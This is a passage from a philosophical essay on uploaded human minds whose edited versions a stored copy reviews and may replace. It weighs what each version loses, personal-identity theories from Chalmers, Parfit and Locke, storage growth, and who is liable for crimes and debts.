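The epilepsy patient lived on after losing her implant. In old-version review, approval ends the judge and rejection ends the altered self.

The judge and the altered self stand to lose very different amounts. Bold Anna remembers everything her judge remembers up to the day of the copy, so approval erases only the judge's experience of the review, perhaps a tenth of a day. Rejection after thirty days erases all thirty days of Bold Anna's experience, three hundred times as much. If an upload runs at 36,500 times human speed and is reviewed daily, rejection erases a century of the altered self's experience, compared with a few hours of the judge's for approval.

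These figures don't include whatever the edit removed. If an upload has deleted its love of music, the judge is the last version of that person who loves music, and if the judge approves the edit, that love is lost too. The judge therefore has more to lose from a drastic change than from a small one, however short the review.

Finney expected that some people would be squeamish about the judge's "death" and tempted to reject a good change just to go on thinking. He thought the procedure was unsuitable for them, but suspected that most people who could copy and overwrite themselves would have to adopt more sophisticated ideas about identity.

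The gatekeeper could remove the temptation by restoring an untouched copy after a rejection instead of letting the judge carry on. The judge would then cease to exist whatever its verdict, so it couldn't save itself by rejecting. This remedy is grim if ending a judge counts as a death, because every rejection would then cause two deaths, the judge's and the rejected self's. Even if every review ended in approval, fifty years of daily reviews would end more than 18,000 judges.

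### Which of them is Anna?

Whether any of these endings is a death depends on what makes somebody the same person over time. The philosopher David Chalmers describes several theories in *Mind Uploading* (2014). On a biological theory, a person survives only if their brain or body does. An upload has neither, so if uploading destroyed Anna's brain, she died then, and the gatekeeper is choosing between two of her successors. The choice would still matter. Chalmers thinks a good enough upload would probably be conscious, and a conscious successor would have a life to lose.

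One could adapt the theory to uploads by making Anna's identity depend on the machine she runs on. If the gatekeeper wakes the judge on a different machine, bold Anna is the real Anna and the judge is a newcomer, so Anna loses nothing if the judge approves. If the judge rejects her, the gatekeeper writes the old copy onto her machine, with the stranger result that she survives the replacement of her entire mind, if the hardware alone makes her who she is. By the same reasoning, she would survive if the gatekeeper replaced her mind with Beth's.

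Psychological theories of personal identity require the right sort of continuity between mental states, including memories. Both the judge and bold Anna have this continuity with Anna as she was before the edit. But they can't both be identical to her, because they would then be identical to each other. Chalmers suggests treating such cases as fission, in which one person splits into two. He cites Parfit's view that the original person stands in a special relation to both successors, and that this relation, rather than identity, is what matters. So before the edit, Anna can face the review fairly calmly, because at least one of her successors will live.

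Bold Anna can't be so calm, because nothing she has thought or done in thirty days will influence the restored Anna's mind. She is like a patient who chats with a surgeon while on a sedative that stops new memories from forming. Nobody thinks that someone has died when the patient wakes with no memory of the conversation. But the conversation lasted only ten minutes, and the patient didn't become a different sort of person during it.

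A closest-continuer theory holds that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Until the review, bold Anna is the only candidate. Once the judge wakes up, there are two candidates, and if psychological similarity decides the matter, the judge is closer to the original. Bold Anna would then stop being Anna because someone started the judge on a machine in another room. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts like this.

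His own main example seems to favour the altered self. Somebody scans a man called Dave and runs the upload, DigiDave, without harming the original body, BioDave. It is natural to think BioDave is still Dave, with Dave's friends and possessions, and DigiDave is a copy. Bold Anna is like BioDave in that she has been running all along, while the judge came out of storage. If the judge isn't Anna while bold Anna exists, it is hard to see how erasing bold Anna could turn the judge into Anna. Rejection would then kill Anna and put a duplicate in her place.

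Chalmers presents this as an argument for pessimism about uploading, but doesn't fully accept it. He thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the case as fission. He also thinks a person could reasonably expect to survive a complete overhaul of their mind done one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. An altered self that has changed gradually can appeal to that continuity when facing a reversion, which would replace that self all at once.

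Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive a similar case, in which a machine destroys them and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent towards the view that the person dies. Those who favoured a psychological theory of personal identity chose survival by 67 per cent to 22, while those who favoured a biological one chose death by 70 to 12. So a gatekeeper with many clients would probably have some who expected to survive a reversion and others who thought it would kill them.

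### Losing a day and losing forty years

Parfit's view allows for something between survival and death. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines that he is an old man about to die, and that a replica who split off from him forty years earlier will outlive him. He considers this better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival. He thinks the outcome would be about as good as surviving if the replica had split off only ten days or ten minutes earlier.

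Bold Anna's relation to her restored self is much the same, except that the copy has spent the interval in storage. A rough measure of her loss is the share of her life that the restored self won't have. If she had lived *A* years before the copy and experienced another *t* years afterwards, that share is

*t*/(*A* + *t*)

For somebody copied at thirty, rejection after a day removes less than 0.01 per cent of the life they have lived. Rejection after thirty days removes about 0.25 per cent, and after ten years it removes 25 per cent. For the fast upload that lives through a century in a day, rejection after one day removes 77 per cent, so Bailey's daily review could come close to killing somebody every time it ended in rejection.

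Delay therefore has a moral drawback as well as the practical one Hanson described. In the model of Anna's single bad change, the best day for the review was the eleventh. If we give the loss to bold Anna as much weight as all the practical drawbacks of going back, the best day becomes the ninth.

The measure is crude because it counts a month in which Anna fell in love the same as any other month, and it leaves out how far the edit changed her values. Someone who has become kind or cruel loses more in a reversion than someone who has learned some Greek. Rejection is therefore most like a death when the change is greatest, which is also when the judge is most likely to want to reject.

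Small losses can also add up to a serious one. If a judge rejected Anna every evening for thirty years, each reversion would take no more than a day from her, but she would never get past the first day.

The loss is smaller if something of the altered self carries over. On Parfit's view, transferring the memories, as Bailey wanted, would preserve a little of the person who formed them, and repair forward would preserve nearly all of her.

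### Letting both versions live

The gatekeeper could avoid erasing anybody by keeping both versions. When Hal 1.0 and its modified version, Hal 1.1, each want to erase the other, Suber thinks questions of murder, suicide and cloning come before the question of paternalism, and that their answers should override whatever we conclude about paternalism. For instance, we might decide that modifying a copy and then destroying it is "justified but for the murder involved".

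A judge who approves an altered self agrees to be erased, which is suicide at worst. If the judge rejects Bold Anna, the gatekeeper erases her without her consent. If she and the judge are separate people, the gatekeeper kills one at the request of the other. If they are the same person, rejection is more like giving up a month of memories, although the version of her who has those memories objects. Anna's consent before the edit doesn't settle whether they are the same person.

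Suber doesn't think keeping both selves is automatically harmless, because if Hal 1.0 preserves several versions of itself, it forces them all to live as members of a family of clones instead of as unique individuals. That seems much less serious than erasure. Keeping both would also solve much of Hanson's problem, because bold Anna would remember her clients and could finish their work. The two Annas would still have to divide the house and the old friends, and Chalmers admits that fission raises uncomfortable questions about whether both successors have the same rights. If the altered self were dangerous, like Gandhi's murderous successor, the police could lock him up as they would any other murderer.

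In the passage that Badger quotes, Bailey's reason for not letting rejected selves live was that the stored minds would outgrow the storage capacity of the universe. If every mind splits in two each day, one mind becomes 2ⁿ minds after *n* days, or about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵ after 250 days. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, which would leave about 55,000 for each mind. If storing a mind takes 10¹⁵ atoms, the atoms run out after 216 days.

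The worry applies even under more cautious assumptions. If only a rejection leaves an extra mind, and one in fifty daily reviews ends in rejection, the number of minds grows by an average of 2 per cent a day. At that rate, they would fill the universe in about 21 years.

But both calculations assume that the rejected selves go on multiplying. If they can live but can't start review processes of their own, even a rejection every day leaves only 251 minds after 250 days. If one review in fifty ended in rejection, about seven minds would be added a year. Bailey had already ruled that an altered self could not start its own gatekeeper. If that rule still applied after a rejection, it would be enough to solve the storage problem without erasing anybody.

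The gatekeeper could also store the rejected self without running it. This would use fewer resources than running it, and the rejected self would lose little if somebody restarted it soon. If nobody ever did, keeping the file would make no difference to the rejected self.

### Crimes by somebody who no longer exists

In his answer to Hanson, Bailey wondered what should happen if the altered self commits a crime and then fails its review. He thought the old mind would have to bear some responsibility, because otherwise "chaos would ensue", but might deserve a lighter punishment.

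The best-known argument for excusing the restored self comes from *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume I*, by the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. He distinguished a man, meaning a living human body, from a person, a thinking being that can recognise itself at different times. He called "person" a forensic term because we use it to decide who did something and what they deserve for it. On his theory, a person is responsible for past actions only as far as they are conscious of them.

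Locke argued that if Socrates awake was never conscious of what Socrates asleep had thought, punishing him for it would be like punishing one twin for what the other did because they look alike. He also noted that the law didn't punish a sane man for what he did while mad, or a madman for what he did while sane. He took this as evidence that people already treat the two as different persons.

The restored Anna is more like the twin than like a man who recovers from madness. The man was at least present at his crime, but the restored Anna was a file in storage when bold Anna committed hers.

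Locke had to explain why courts punish a man for what he did while drunk, even if he never remembers it. He answered that judges can't reliably tell real forgetting from pretence, so they don't accept forgetting as an excuse. He expected God, who can tell, to be fairer. The gatekeeper's records would remove this difficulty for human courts, because they would show exactly which copy the gatekeeper restored and what that copy could remember.

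But memory transfers cause trouble for Locke's test. He held that anyone who became conscious of the actions of Nestor, a king who fought at Troy, would be the same person as Nestor. By this test, the restored Anna is guilty of a theft if the gatekeeper gives her the memory of it, and innocent if it doesn't. Locke saw that a mind might remember doing something that somebody else did. He trusted God's goodness to prevent this mistake where reward or punishment depended on it, but trusting a computer program to do so is harder to justify.

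American law gives memory less weight. Vernon Madison, the prisoner in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), killed a police officer in 1985. After several strokes on death row, he had dementia and said he could no longer remember the killing. By then both sides agreed that forgetting a crime doesn't by itself make an execution unconstitutional, and the Court confirmed this by five to three. The test is whether the prisoner can rationally understand why the state wants to execute him.

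Justice Kagan's opinion compares this with your first day at school. You probably don't remember it, but if your mother said you had hit a classmate and the teachers had sent you home, you would easily understand the story. Memory loss can still matter if it combines with other impairments to prevent that understanding, and dementia can prevent it just as delusions can. The Court returned the case to the Alabama court without deciding whether Madison understood.

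The restored Anna would pass this test easily, since she could watch a recording of the theft and see why the owner was angry. But nobody disputed that Madison was the man who fired the gun. Anna's defence is that the thief was somebody else, and the ruling doesn't address that.

### Blame, punishment and compensation

People might blame the restored Anna, punish her or make her pay, and the case for each is different.

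Bold Anna is to blame for the theft because she decided to commit it. The earlier Anna may deserve blame for creating bold Anna and letting her loose. Suber compares a machine that edits itself while responsible for other people's safety to a pilot who drinks on the job. If Anna had deleted her sense of guilt and gone straight to work in a bank, she would have been reckless. But if she had only tried to improve her memory for faces, she could hardly have expected to become a thief.

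Punishing the restored Anna for the theft would achieve little. The thief no longer exists, so the punishment would neither give her what she deserved nor stop her from stealing again. The threat of it also wouldn't have done much to deter bold Anna, unless she cared what happened to her replacement. A penalty for the earlier Anna's recklessness makes more sense, because it gives people a reason to choose safer edits and test them in confinement. It would also normally be lighter than the penalty for the crime, as Bailey suggested.

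Bold Anna could still face punishment if the gatekeeper had stored her. Erasing her would destroy the only suspect before her trial, along with her memories of who had helped her. If erasure is a death, it would also be a far harsher sentence than any court would pass for theft, imposed by a judge who is neither impartial nor qualified. An altered self that expects to be erased before it can be imprisoned has nothing to fear from a prison sentence. It would have more to fear if it knew that a court could restart it.

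Compensation doesn't depend on finding anyone guilty, because the owner of the stolen money has lost the same amount whichever Anna took it. If the money is still in Anna's account, the restored Anna should give it back, just as an innocent person who inherits a stolen painting should. If bold Anna has spent it, there is still a good case for making the restored Anna pay. She chose to run the experiment and would have kept any improvement it produced, while the owner never agreed to take part. Insurance could spread the cost.

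### Why going back can't cancel a debt

Suppose the law did not hold the restored Anna liable for anything bold Anna had done. On Monday, Anna stores a copy of herself and makes a change that her judge is certain to reject. On Tuesday, she borrows 50,000 dollars and pays off her mortgage. On Wednesday, she fails her review. The restored Anna has lost two days but owns her house outright, and the lender has nobody to sue.

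Honest borrowers would pay for this. If one borrower in fifty reverted before repaying anything, lenders would have to collect about 2 per cent more from the rest to break even. If one in five did, they would have to collect 25 per cent more. Lenders might prefer not to lend to anyone with a backup, and people would then have to give up the safeguard to get a mortgage.

Crimes could work the same way. If Anna plans a robbery before storing the copy, the restored Anna will remember the plan and be as guilty as someone who hires a robber. But if she thinks of it only afterwards, her altered self can rob a bank and leave the money to the restored Anna, who didn't plan the robbery and won't remember it. Making her return whatever she gained would remove much of the incentive without punishing her for something she didn't do. It wouldn't discourage a crime committed out of hatred, which is another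 reason to keep the altered self available for trial.

Making the restored self liable for everything would create the opposite problem. An altered self that wanted to avoid rejection could borrow two million dollars, give the money away, and tell the judge that whoever replaced her would have to repay the loan. The judge might then approve a mind it feared because it couldn't afford to take on the debt.

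The gatekeeper could prevent this by setting and publishing a limit on what the altered self may borrow before its review. The restored Anna would owe any debt up to that limit, and anyone who lent more would do so at their own risk. Anyone bold Anna had robbed or injured would have had no chance to check the limit, so it shouldn't reduce what the restored Anna owes them.
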